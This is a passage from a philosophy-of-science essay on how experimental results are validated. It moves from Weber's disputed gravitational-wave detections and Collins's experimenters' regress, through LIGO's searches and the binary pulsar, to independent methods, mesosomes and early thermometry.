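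Weber also mistakenly compared data that his detector and Douglass's in Rochester had recorded four hours apart, because one laboratory used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. He had told a conference that the comparison showed an excess of coincidences of 2.6 standard deviations at a delay of 1.2 seconds. The delay seemed right because the Rochester clock had a deliberate offset of one second and a small error, but no wave could have caused an excess in data recorded four hours apart. Weber replied that he had not claimed this as a positive result, and that the excess was larger after the correction.

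Chance alone produces an excess of 2.6 standard deviations about once in 200 tries, so this could have been bad luck. The excess is more worrying if Weber's group made many tries. Garwin reported Weber as saying that when the group failed to find an excess, "we try harder", though Weber said Garwin had misreported him. The 1973 paper says that coincidences did not appear on every tape or with every reasonable computer program. Whenever the coincidences disappeared, the group found that a detector had become noisier or that a program change had added noise. They demonstrated one such source of noise with a test signal, so the explanation may have been right. But if they looked for faults only when the coincidences disappeared, they would have discarded bad data only when it went against them.

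Levine showed how much selection could inflate the number of coincidences. He generated two streams of random numbers, which contained no signal, and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried all nine combinations of three thresholds per stream and kept the one with the most coincidences at zero delay. He found 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 he expected by chance, an excess of about six standard deviations.

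Choosing the best of nine combinations raised each segment by about one standard deviation on average. Over 40 segments this adds up to about 40 single-segment standard deviations, but the random scatter in the total grows only as the square root of 40, to about 6.3. The overall excess is therefore 40/6.3, or about 6.3 standard deviations of the total, close to what Levine found.

Garwin called this an extreme example. It does not prove that Weber chose his thresholds this way, and Weber denied doing so. In 1976 his group published results for a range of thresholds and found an excess at all of them, from 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold to more than 4 at some others. Franklin writes in his account of this later work, Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, that nobody tried to answer this defence because Weber had by then lost all credibility in the field. This fits Collins's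 picture better than most of the story does, because the physicists had stopped considering Weber's evidence, though they may have had good reasons.

Finally, Weber's peak was too narrow. He filtered his signal to a narrow band of frequencies, which spreads a sudden pulse out over time. Levine simulated the apparatus and found that real pulses should have produced coincidences across several neighbouring delays, but Weber's fell into a single interval of a tenth of a second. Garwin therefore claimed that gravitational waves could not have caused the excess.

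These objections weaken Collins's second premise. A physicist can see that a program is counting separate events as coincidences, or that two clocks are four hours apart, without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. The argument about the filter relies on the theory of Weber's electronics, not of the waves. But the objections show only that Weber's evidence was poor, not that no waves of this strength were reaching the Earth. To show that, physicists had to rely on the detectors that detected nothing, so they had to know what those detectors could detect.

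### Two ways of looking for a pulse

The main technical disagreement was about how to recognise a pulse in a bar that is already vibrating. One can picture the vibration as an arrow, with its length showing the size of the vibration and its direction showing the phase, or the point the bar has reached in its cycle. In suitable units, the energy of the vibration is the square of the arrow's length. Suppose the arrow has length *r* and a pulse adds a small arrow of length *d* at an angle *φ* to it. The new energy is

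*r*² + 2*rd* cos *φ* + *d*².

Weber's critics used a linear method. They measured the arrow before and after, corrected for the vibration's natural decay, and subtracted the first arrow from the second. Apart from noise, this gives *d*, however the bar was vibrating before. Weber used a non-linear method, looking for sudden changes in energy. A pulse changes the energy by 2*rd* cos *φ* + *d*², which depends on both *r* and *φ*.

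If the bar has a thermal energy of 1 and the pulse would give a bar at rest an energy of 0.01, the energy can change by anything from −0.19 to +0.21. A tiny pulse can therefore look about twenty times as large as it is, which helps to explain why Weber thought his method was so sensitive. But if the pulse arrives a quarter-cycle out of phase with the existing vibration, the energy rises by only 0.01. The existing vibration can also make the random kicks from heat look larger.

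Levine (2004), in *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments, 1960-1975*, notes that every other group used the linear method. That made the method a good candidate for a fault they all shared. Weber conceded that the linear method was better at finding the short pulses that most physicists expected, but suggested that the real pulses were longer. He later added that, with his method, one large pulse could cross the threshold several times and produce several coincidences. Levine replied that the same would happen with noise, so the signal would not stand out any better.

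According to Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the critics also tested Weber's suggestion directly. They ran his non-linear method on their own data, searched for long pulses, and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another's results. Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp, who made their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible, tried both methods on their data and saw no hint of an effect with either. They published this only in 1978, after most physicists had made up their minds, so it supports their verdict but cannot have caused it.

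### Calibration with an electric force

Calibration seems to offer a way out of the regress, because it tests the detector on an input whose correct reading is known. Nobody could produce a gravitational wave, so the physicists used an electric force as a surrogate signal. They placed a metal plate near one end of the bar and applied an alternating voltage. The force depends on the square of the electric field, so Weber's group drove the plate at 830 cycles per second to shake the bar at 1,660. They could calculate how much energy this would give a bar at rest and check whether the detector recorded it.

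The energy of a pulse can be measured in units of *kT*, the average thermal energy of the bar's vibration at room temperature. Weber's group estimated that their pair of detectors would record 20 per cent of pulses of energy *kT* as coincidences, 5 per cent of pulses of *kT*/10, and 1 per cent of pulses of *kT*/60. They claimed about seven coincidences a day. If the same efficiencies applied to their search, about 35 pulses of energy *kT* must have been arriving each day, or about 700 of energy *kT*/60. The larger pulses are hard to reconcile with Tyson's results, because his heavier bar showed no sudden vibration above half the thermal average in six weeks, though at the lower frequency. So if Weber's group was detecting real pulses, they were probably very weak and arriving by the hundreds each day.

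Levine and Garwin calibrated their own detector more thoroughly. They gave the bar 100 pulses of energy 3*kT* at random times and had their usual program search the data without a record of the pulse times. The program found 98 of them. Over 27 days in December 1973, the detector produced about 41 million readings, and only one was well above the noise.

One can calculate the limits of this test from their figures. The probability of noise alone giving a reading above an energy *E* was about exp(−*E*/0.063*kT*). For *E* = 1.1*kT* this is about 1 in 38 million, so noise should have produced roughly one such reading in the whole run. A pulse larger than that would have been easy to notice. But noise would have produced more than 10,000 readings above 0.5*kT*, and a weak pulse would have been indistinguishable from them. The IBM result was therefore strong evidence against large pulses but much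 weaker evidence against hundreds of tiny ones.

To apply their result to Weber, the critics had to estimate the size of his pulses. Logan reports that Garwin's group, Tyson's group and Vladimir Braginskii's group in Moscow each calculated that Weber's detectors were at least ten times less sensitive than he claimed. If so, his pulses must have been large, and the other detectors should have found them.

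Franklin argued in 1994 that calibration helped to break the circle. The critics had put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. According to Franklin, Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method, so the critics' failure to detect waves was more credible than Weber's success. Franklin slightly overstates Weber's failure with the pulses, since Weber's group did report finding some. But the group estimated that it would miss four out of five coincidences even when the pulse had as much energy as the bar's own thermal vibration, which supports Franklin's comparison.

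Collins replies that calibration did not have to settle the dispute, because one could question whether the electric force mimics a gravitational wave. The force acts on one end of the bar, while a wave would strain the whole bar. The pulses might also differ in length or shape. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept electrostatic calibration.

Even a gravitational surrogate would not have forced Weber to give up. In 1967, he and Joel Sinsky had shaken a smaller aluminium cylinder with sound until it nearly broke, and had measured its changing gravitational pull on a detector. Collins says that Weber could have rejected this surrogate too, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave from a distant one. He might have justified this with his 1970 suggestion that a wave could release energy already stored in the metal, which would make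 the bar more sensitive than expected. Drever's group tested that idea by feeding small pulses into their bar for two months, and none was amplified enough to detect. But a determined defender could say that only a real wave releases the energy.

Collins is right that calibrating with a surrogate signal cannot show that the surrogate resembles a gravitational wave. But this matters less for comparing two detectors than for deciding what either of them can detect. To detect a wave, the bar must vibrate in response to it, and the electronics and software must then register the vibration. An electric pulse tests the second step quite well, though not the first. Weber and his critics used bars of similar design, so if waves act on aluminium in some unexpected way, they should do so in all the laboratories. The detectors differed mainly in their electronics and software, which calibration does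 test.

There are two ways to resist this. One is to claim that Weber's method is better for signals shaped differently from the calibration pulses, so it mattered that the critics also tried his method and looked for longer pulses. The other is to say that Weber's bars had some special property that the others lacked. Logic can't rule this out, but anyone who claims it should suggest what the property is and how to test for it. Weber often did this, but as his critics tested his suggestions one after another, he had to rely on less and less plausible ones.

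### An old sceptical argument

Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras made a different objection in 2002, in *The experimenters' regress: from skepticism to argumentation*. According to PhilArchive, they claimed that Sextus Empiricus, a Greek philosopher of around AD 200, had anticipated the regress. Ancient sceptics argued that people need a criterion to tell true claims from false ones, but can defend it only by appealing to claims they already take to be true. Collins's version replaces the criterion with a good instrument and the true claims with correct results.

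If this is right, the regress is not specific to gravitational-wave detectors. The sceptic's argument applies just as well to a kitchen thermometer, which cooks use successfully. Godin and Gingras also argued that sociologists less concerned with "frightening philosophers" would not need the regress and could simply study how scientists argue and persuade one another.

Collins replied the same year, calling the comparison with Sextus "delicious" and describing the regress as "philosophical sociology". His later work shows more clearly that he wants to use the regress to explain why scientists come to believe one thing instead of another, without answering that they believed it because it was true. If the data did not force scientists to agree, something else must have helped, and he looks for what that was. He calls this approach methodological relativism, and says that since 1981 he has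 not thought it could prove anything about whether the physical world is a social construct.

This is a reasonable defence of the regress as a research method, but it makes the regress less threatening to science. A sociologist can ignore whether a claim is true in order to study how people came to believe it, but that does not mean those people had no good evidence. The thermometer and Weber's bars also still differ in practice, because nobody disputes the boiling-water check, while Weber's critics had to argue for every substitute they used.

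### What Collins and Franklin agree on

Franklin and Collins began by insulting each other but later wrote a paper together. In 2016 they agreed that it is no longer possible to deny that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component. They said their remaining disagreement was about how to study history and what particular scientists had intended, and no longer about a deep principle of knowledge. Collins had interviewed the physicists during the dispute, while Franklin had mostly used published papers. This probably affected their conclusions, since Franklin later found that physicists were much ruder about Weber in conversation than in print.

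Collins and Franklin still disagree about why physicists rejected Weber's claim. Collins thinks that the evidence did not compel them to reject it. They could have interpreted the results differently, and he thinks Garwin's intervention was crucial in getting them to blame Weber's experiment rather than their own. Franklin thinks that the negative results accumulated until a rational community was bound to reject the claim. Collins's view is compatible with the critics having had good reasons for their verdict, and he denies saying that they behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

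*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes roughly this middle position. It argues that the experimental evidence alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that physicists also had reasons to trust some experimenters more than others. On this view, a social fact can be evidence. If a group makes a programming error, mixes up its clocks and does not explain clearly how it selects its data, others have good reason to trust its next result less, even before they find anything wrong with it.

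The case therefore supports Collins's claim that replication alone did not decide the matter. The early replications differed from Weber's experiment in ways that might have mattered, and more of them would not have removed a fault that they all shared. The case does not support the stronger claim that nobody could have had good reasons to decide. The critics found errors that they could demonstrate without knowing whether the waves existed, tried Weber's method on their own data, and measured how well their detectors found known pulses. It was still logically possible that Weber was right, and he defended his results until he died in 2000, but the critics' work made it unreasonable to rely on them. The gravitational waves that the LIGO observatory first detected in 2015 were far weaker than the signals Weber had reported, so the detection did not vindicate his results.

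Franklin also doubts how much we can learn about other experiments from this one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he says it is not at all typical, because in most experiments the surrogate signal is clearly adequate. For example, a chemist can check a new spectrometer against the known spectrum of hydrogen. This is a fair objection to treating the regress as a problem for all of science. But physicists know that hydrogen is a good test because they have studied many spectra, and nobody had yet studied a gravitational wave. The more unfamiliar the phenomenon, the less typical the experiment is likely to be, and the harder experimenters will have to work to show that their surrogate is a fair test.

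## Checking a theory-dependent result by other routes: LIGO and the argument from independence

Like Weber, LIGO's scientists began with no confirmed gravitational wave against which to test their detectors. By Collins's count, physicists made about half a dozen claims between Weber's and 2015, all with more sensitive instruments than his, and other physicists disputed and then rejected them. On 14 September 2015, LIGO's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded a signal that lasted about a fifth of a second. Nobody in mainstream physics doubted LIGO's claim to have detected a gravitational wave, although its scientists had used general relativity both to search for the signal and to work out what had caused it. They could defend the claim partly because they had also reached some of their conclusions without assuming the theory.

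### Searching with and without templates

Each detector sends laser light along two arms, 4 kilometres long and at right angles to each other. A gravitational wave stretches one arm while it shrinks the other, which produces a difference in length of

Δ*L* = *hL*,

where *L* is the length of an arm and *h* is the strain. The strain peaked at 10⁻²¹, so the difference was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Many other things disturb the output by more than this, so the analysts need software to pick out a wave.

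The software that first found the signal did not use waveforms from general relativity. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions*, explain that it looks for bursts of unusual power in both detectors at about the same time. It then reconstructs the wave that best fits both records, and gives the event a score:

*η* = √(2*E*c / (1 + *E*n/*E*c)).

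Here *E*c is the energy the two records have in common, and *E*n is the energy left over when the software subtracts the reconstructed wave. A loud disturbance at one site leaves a lot of energy after the subtraction, so it gets a low score. The software reported the September signal within three minutes, and the signal scored 20.

The team used Weber's time-shift method on a much larger scale to find out how often noise would score as highly. They shifted one detector's record by whole seconds, far longer than the hundredth of a second a wave could take to travel between the sites. By repeating this more than 1.6 million times, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years of noise.

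The other kind of search is matched filtering, which compares the data with signals calculated in advance. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, reports that the team used about 250,000 of these templates. Each is the signal that general relativity predicts for two compact objects of particular masses and spins. In its simplest form, the score is

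*ρ* = Σ *dᵢtᵢ* / √(Σ *tᵢ*²),

where *dᵢ* is the *i*th reading, in units of the typical noise, and *tᵢ* is the template's value at that moment. Suppose a signal covers 100 readings but is only half as large as the noise in each. No single reading would stand out, but a template of the right shape would score about 0.5 × √100 = 5, or five standard deviations above what noise gives on average. If the template's shape were only 60 per cent right, the score would fall to about 3.

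| Search | Assumption about the signal's shape | Rate at which noise does as well | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess power | None | 1 in 8,400 years | 4.4 standard deviations |
| Excess power | The frequency rises with time | Less than 1 in 22,500 years | 4.6 standard deviations |
| Matched filtering | It matches a template from general relativity | Less than 1 in 203,000 years | More than 5.1 standard deviations |

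The rate at which noise alone matches a template does not depend on whether general relativity is true, even though matched filtering looks circular because its templates assume the theory. The LIGO team measured this rate by running the templates on the time-shifted data. If the templates were wrong, LIGO would be likely to miss real waves, but it would not report false ones more often than this rate.

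The template-free search shows that the signal was there even if the theory had its shape wrong. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the templates in turn help guard against noise, which can more easily pass for a signal in a search that accepts almost any shape. In the time-shifted data, Abbott and colleagues found accidental disturbances so alike at both sites that only the impossible delay showed they weren't real signals, though none of the strongest looked anything like two black holes merging.

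This check works better for some signals than for others. LIGO's next confirmed detection, in December 2015, was weaker and spread over a longer time, and the team reported in *GW151226* (2016) that matched filtering was essential to finding it. Detecting weaker signals may therefore depend more on the templates, although Doboszewski and Elder mention two later events that stood out more clearly in the template-free search.

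Both searches also use the same two detectors, and, as with Weber's bars, time shifts cannot reveal a disturbance that reaches both sites together. To rule this out, the team exposed the detectors to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration, and measured the response. They then checked the sensors around each site and concluded that nothing recorded during that second could explain more than 6 per cent of the signal.

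### Secret test signals

The LIGO team calibrated the detectors by pushing on the mirrors with a second laser, much as Weber's group had pushed on their bar with an electric force. The team could also move the mirrors in the pattern of a simulated wave. But an analyst who knows a test is under way may be unusually quick to recognise the signal.

Before 2015, LIGO therefore ran blind injections, in which a few people secretly added a fake signal and everyone else analysed the data as usual. Collins followed two of them, the "Equinox Event" and "Big Dog". The injections rehearsed the whole process, including the arguments about whether to believe the result. Like other surrogate signals, they could not show that a real wave would move the mirrors in the same way.

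Collins argues that even these signals did not settle what the analysts should conclude. The analysis depended on assumptions and customary procedures that nobody could prove correct by logic or calculation, so the scientists had to agree on them. In the 2015 analysis, for example, a real wave in one detector sometimes lines up with noise in the other when analysts shift the records, and they count the pair as a false alarm. They could avoid this by removing the wave from the data first, but they should do that only if the wave is real, which is what they are trying to find out.

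The team left the September signal in the data when they judged it, which could only make it look less significant. After accepting it, they took it out to judge the second-strongest event, which noise would match about once every 2.3 years. Collins is right that they had to make such choices, but none of those in the table could have made the September signal a plausible accident, whereas a reasonable physicist could have either accepted or rejected the weaker event.

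Collins himself believed in the September signal within days. He thinks its acceptance lets later experimenters judge a detector partly by whether it finds waves.

### Three conclusions from one signal

LIGO's scientists concluded that a gravitational wave had passed, that it came from the merger of two black holes of about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass, and that general relativity describes such mergers correctly. Each conclusion required more theory than the one before.

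To show that a gravitational wave had passed, LIGO researchers had to measure a strain at both detector sites and rule out other causes. They could do this without the waveform templates derived from general relativity, so the conclusion is not circular.

For the black holes, they could start with a fairly simple calculation. As two bodies spiral together, the frequency *f* of their waves rises. In general relativity, its rate of increase is proportional to

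ℳ^(5/3) *f*^(11/3), where ℳ = (*m*₁*m*₂)^(3/5) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)^(1/5).

Physicists call ℳ the chirp mass. The September signal gave a value of about 30 solar masses, so the two bodies together had at least about 70, before any correction for the expansion of the universe. They were circling each other 75 times a second when the signal peaked. By Newton's law, two equal bodies of that total mass would then be only about 350 kilometres apart, which is too close for ordinary stars. Two neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, would be too light. A neutron star and a black hole would need such a large total mass to give this chirp mass that they would merge at a much lower frequency, so the only known objects that fit were two black holes.

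The more exact masses come from fitting complete general-relativistic waveforms to the data. This is circular only if someone then uses the fitted black holes as evidence for general relativity.

Suppose general relativity is wrong, and the frequency of a real merger rises 10 per cent faster than the theory predicts for the same masses. Analysts who assume the theory will choose a chirp mass that is too large by a factor of 1.1^(3/5), or about 6 per cent. The theory's curve will then fit the early part of the signal perfectly, so they will not notice a discrepancy.

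The analysts might notice the mistake later in the signal. After the merger, the new black hole vibrates briefly, and a heavier one vibrates at a lower frequency. They would expect a frequency about 6 per cent lower than they observed, unless the theory was also wrong about the vibration by a matching amount. LIGO's team made this kind of comparison in 2015 and found that the final black hole's mass and spin calculated from the early part of the signal agreed with the values from the late part. But even using the whole signal, they knew the final mass only to within about 4 solar masses in 62, so they could easily have missed a discrepancy of 6 per cent.

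The circularity that worries Doboszewski and Elder is therefore most serious for errors that the analysts can hide by adjusting the masses and spins. Errors that affect different parts of the signal differently are easier to expose.

### Five remedies

Doboszewski and Elder describe five ways to reduce the risk that a theory-laden method will mislead people.

| Remedy | What scientists do | Use for a single merger of black holes |
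|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Study the same object by another kind of observation | None, because the one signal is all they will ever have |
| Weakening | Vary the theoretical assumptions and widen the error bars to match | Little, because the masses would become too vague to be informative |
| Explicit rivals | Calculate what a particular rival theory predicts and compare it with the data | Some, for the few rivals with calculated signals |
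| Generic effects | Look for an effect that many rivals would produce | Some, such as searching for echoes |
| Parameterization | Add adjustable terms to the accepted theory and see whether the data favour them | Extensive |

Independent evidence works better for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because astronomers can estimate its mass from the orbits of nearby stars. The Event Horizon Telescope team used a form of weakening for its picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87, making images with several methods and then blurring them all to match the least sharp. It also compared its observations with alternatives to black holes, including wormholes and dense objects called boson stars.

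Physicists can look for generic effects without a complete rival theory. If the merged object had a surface instead of a black hole's horizon, the surface might reflect some of the gravitational waves and produce echoes after the main signal. Physicists began searching for these echoes soon after the first detections, but had not found any when Doboszewski and Elder reviewed the searches.

Parameterization is the most useful of the five for LIGO. General relativity predicts a set of coefficients that describe how a signal develops as the two bodies approach each other. Analysts can replace each predicted coefficient *p* with

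*p*(1 + *δ*),

and let the data determine *δ*. If the theory is correct, *δ* should be close to zero. This covers rival theories that nobody has yet worked out, as long as their signals resemble those of general relativity closely enough for a few extra terms to describe the difference. It would be a poor way to discover that the theory was wrong in some completely different manner.

### A test in 2025

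On 14 January 2025, LIGO recorded its clearest signal up to then, from the merger of two black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2025) uses the signal to study how the resulting black hole vibrated. According to general relativity, a newly merged black hole vibrates at several frequencies at once, each fading at its own rate, and its mass and spin determine all the frequencies and rates. Measuring one vibration therefore gives the mass and spin, and measuring a second tests the theory, because it might not match the same mass and spin.

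The collaborations first fitted two fading vibrations of any frequency to the data, and found that both broadly matched the predictions of general relativity. They then assumed that the main vibration followed the theory, and measured how far the faster-fading one departed from it. About two thousandths of a second after the peak, its frequency was about 9 per cent higher than predicted, with a 90 per cent range from about 19 per cent lower to 46 per cent higher. General relativity passed the test, but a theory that predicted a frequency 20 per cent higher would have passed too.

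The researchers obtained a much more precise result by using the whole signal and assuming that general relativity holds until the merger. The final black hole's main vibration then had a frequency 2 per cent higher than predicted, give or take 2 per cent, and the time it took to fade was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. The greater precision comes partly from assuming more of the theory. If the theory is wrong about the approach of the two black holes, it may give the wrong mass and spin for the final black hole, and so the wrong frequency to compare with the data.

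An earlier combination of 17 signals had agreed less well with the theory, as the main vibration took about 16 per cent longer to fade than predicted (range zero to 34 per cent). The collaborations call this a mild tension and suggest several possible causes, including unusual noise, the small number of events and bias in how they select signals. Any of these could be right, but people who trust a theory tend to look for such explanations mainly when the data disagree with it. The better agreement in 2025 is reassuring because it came from a new and much clearer signal.

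### The binary pulsar and the theorists' regress

Long before LIGO detected anything, astronomers had evidence for gravitational waves that did not require a gravitational-wave detector. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a neutron star that sends out regular radio pulses, in orbit around another compact star. Each orbit takes just under eight hours. Taylor and his colleagues timed the pulses for several years, and in 1978 Taylor announced that the orbit was shrinking at the rate expected if the two stars were losing energy as gravitational waves.

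Experimentally, this evidence has almost nothing in common with LIGO's. The astronomers used a radio telescope and observed the source of the waves instead of their effect on Earth. But they still needed a theoretical prediction for the rate. Kennefick (2018), in *Relativistic Lighthouses*, explains that this came from the quadrupole formula, which Einstein published in 1918 for the energy that moving masses lose as gravitational waves. Einstein's derivation assumed very weak gravity and did not cover stars that hold each other in orbit. Some theorists doubted that the formula applied to such stars, and a few doubted that the stars emitted waves at all.

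When Taylor announced his result, someone in the audience asked which prediction he was using. Taylor did not know that theorists disagreed about the prediction. The session chairman whispered the name of a well-known textbook, and Taylor later realised that the book only set the calculation as an exercise.

Kennefick thinks the theorists were caught in a regress like the one Collins described. Their calculations involved difficult approximations, and no fixed procedure can establish that someone has made these properly. Theorists are therefore tempted to judge a calculation by its answer, but they need a sound calculation to know what the answer should be. These theorists looked to an experiment for help, much as Collins's experimenters can look to theory. The sceptics Peter Havas, Fred Cooperstock and Arnold Rosenblum objected that Taylor could not claim to have confirmed general relativity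 until somebody had established what the theory predicted.

This was a fair objection to calling the result a test of general relativity, but a weaker one to the claim that the pulsar was losing energy as gravitational waves, because the formula's prediction could easily have failed to match the observations. A rival theory by Nathan Rosen even implied that the stars should move apart. Rosen agreed that the observations contradicted his theory after the physicist Clifford Will explained this in a lecture he attended.

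The astronomers also had to exclude other reasons for the orbit to shrink, such as gas between the stars or tides in the companion. In the 1980s their measurements drifted slightly away from the prediction. Taylor and the theorist Thibault Damour traced the discrepancy to the different paths of the pulsar and the solar system around the galaxy. They then suggested assuming the formula was correct and using the pulsar to measure the galaxy's rotation. Kennefick takes this as a sign that the controversy was over, since physicists had begun to use the prediction as a tool. Counting the same measurement as a further test of the formula would be circular, but later measurements of the galaxy by other methods agreed with the formula, as did a second system, in which both stars are visible pulsars.

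Kennefick does not think the case decides between Collins and Franklin. The sceptics had run out of good physical arguments, but they also lacked the standing among astronomers to challenge the data. Other physicists also trusted Taylor because of his reputation for careful work.

The pulsar observations and LIGO's detection each answer a doubt about the other. Before 2015, Cooperstock and a few others argued that the accepted theory was right about sources such as the pulsar but wrong about detectors. LIGO's detection answered that objection. The pulsar, in turn, supports the account of energy loss that physicists use to calculate a chirp mass. But its two stars are still far apart, so it gives little direct evidence about the last moments before two black holes merge.

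### Why agreement counts

Ian Hacking gave the best-known version of the argument from independence in his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Biologists had seen small dark spots in blood platelets with an electron microscope, and wanted to know whether the microscope had created them. They found the same spots in the same arrangement with a fluorescence microscope, which works by different physical processes. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence for two unrelated processes to produce the same false pattern.

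Peter Kosso and Sylvia Culp applied the idea to theory-ladenness. Kosso argued that an observation that depends on theory can still be objective if that theory is independent of the one being tested. Culp argued in 1995 that scientists can break Collins's circle by using several techniques that depend on different theories. If the techniques agree, the assumptions of any one of them are unlikely to explain the result.

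The argument is only as good as the independence. Suppose two methods each detect a real effect 90 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If they are independent, both will report a real effect with a probability of 0.81 and a false one with a probability of 0.0025, so the likelihood ratio is 324. Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a fault that misleads both methods at once. The probability that both give a false alarm becomes about

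0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03² ≈ 0.021,

and the ratio falls to about 39. For a claim that began with a probability of 0.1, one method would raise it to 0.67 and two independent methods to 0.97, but these two would raise it only to 0.81.

The Event Horizon Telescope team estimated the size of the black hole in M87 in three ways and got the same answer each time. But as Doboszewski and Elder explain, all three used the same collection of simulations, which assumed general relativity. The agreement shows that the result did not depend on how the team fitted the simulations to the data, but it cannot show that the simulations were right.

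For the same reason, nobody should multiply the false-alarm rates of LIGO's two kinds of search. Both searches examined the same data, so their detections of the September signal were not independent. The template-free search is valuable because it removes one assumption.

According to Yetman's *Annotated bibliography* (2023), the philosopher Robert Hudson argues more generally that agreement between methods does not justify a conclusion by itself, and that astrophysicists often rely on what he calls targeted testing. They choose an additional method because it can answer a specific question that the existing evidence leaves open. This describes LIGO well, but independence still matters, because the new method can answer the question only if it avoids the assumption in doubt.

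### The dispute over mesosomes

Philosophers have tested these ideas on a mistake in biology. From the 1950s, biologists who looked at bacteria with electron microscopes saw pockets in the cell membrane, which they named mesosomes. Many laboratories found them, and biologists suggested that they helped cells divide or produce energy. But most of the laboratories had first preserved the bacteria with chemicals. When biologists froze the cells rapidly instead, they saw few mesosomes or none. By the 1980s most had concluded that the preparation had created the mesosomes.

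Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that no general principle such as independence explains this change of mind. The techniques gave conflicting results for years, and biologists kept revising their views about which to trust. Culp replied that the evidence against mesosomes came to depend on a wider range of independent techniques, while the evidence for them depended on a narrower set of assumptions about how to prepare the cells. Hudson disagreed with both, arguing that biologists asked which procedures were reliable and then accepted whatever those procedures showed. He added that if they had only looked for agreement, they would have had good reason to believe in mesosomes, because so many experiments had found them.

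Hudson's point is strong against counting experiments but weaker against Culp, because most of those experiments shared the step that caused the error. The most informative comparison was between cells frozen with and without chemical treatment beforehand. The treated cells had many more mesosomes, although the microscope and freezing method were the same. Culp can call freezing an independent route because it avoids the chemicals, and Hudson can call the comparison a check on the chemicals' reliability. Either way, biologists had to suspect the chemicals before they could know which comparison to make.

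## Building an instrument and its concept together: the case of temperature

The people who made the first thermometers had to work out what temperature was while building the instruments to measure it. They had no trusted instrument for temperature, no other way of measuring it, and no agreed account of what it was. The biologists who came to doubt mesosomes, by contrast, already had microscopes they trusted and more than one way of preparing cells.

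### Chang's problem

The philosopher Hasok Chang described their difficulty in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, gives his argument in four steps:

1. People want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the length of a column of mercury.
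3. The inference requires a law, X = *f*(Y).
4. To find or test *f* by experiment, they would need values of both Y and X, but they have no values of X until they know *f*.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, after the Greek word for law.

Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. Makers marked the level of the liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. Each scale is correct only if its liquid expands evenly with temperature, so at most one of them could be right. Nobody in the eighteenth century could use another kind of thermometer to find out which scale, if any, was right, because every kind was open to the same doubt.

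One way out is to define temperature by the expansion of mercury. The mercury thermometer would then never be wrong, but nobody could discover anything about how mercury expands with temperature, and a maker who preferred alcohol could define temperature by alcohol instead.

### From touch to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable but good enough to tell that a fire is hotter than snow. The earliest instruments, which historians call thermoscopes, contained a liquid that rose or fell with heat. They had no meaningful numerical scale, so they could show only which of two things was hotter. People had reason to trust them because their results matched touch in clear cases.

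People could then use a thermoscope to correct touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The liquid in a thermoscope stands at the same height on both sides of the bowl. Most people would believe the thermoscope, even though they first trusted it because it agreed with touch. They need only the assumption that the water in the bowl has one temperature, not a theory of heat.

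To compare readings from different instruments, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU quotes Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. According to the 1842 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, Robert Boyle proposed using the freezing point of aniseed oil, and Halley suggested marking thermometers in a deep pit, where the temperature hardly changes with the seasons.

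A thermoscope is enough to test whether a point is fixed; a thermometer isn't needed. The maker can put the thermoscope in melting ice on many days and see whether the liquid returns to the same mark, without knowing what number the mark should have. Boiling water turned out to be less constant than people had assumed. It boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure falls, and in a smooth vessel it can become several degrees hotter than usual before it boils. Makers had to specify the conditions before they could rely on boiling water as a fixed point.

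### De Luc's mixtures

Fixed points do not help with the temperatures between them. In 1772, the naturalist Jean-André De Luc published an attempt to find these without relying on a thermometer. If he mixed a mass *m*₁ of water at temperature *t*₁ with a mass *m*₂ at *t*₂, he expected the mixture to have the temperature

(*m*₁*t*₁ + *m*₂*t*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a mixture of equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should have a temperature of 40. At that calculated temperature, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. He concluded that mercury was the best of them.

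The formula assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and De Luc could not check this without a thermometer he already trusted. Others rejected the assumption but disagreed about whether his mixtures were hotter or colder than he had calculated. Many investigators thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. John Dalton argued in 1808 that the mixtures were hotter, because hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, which Dalton thought reduced their capacity for caloric. René-Just Haüy's version of the caloric theory implied that the mixtures were colder.

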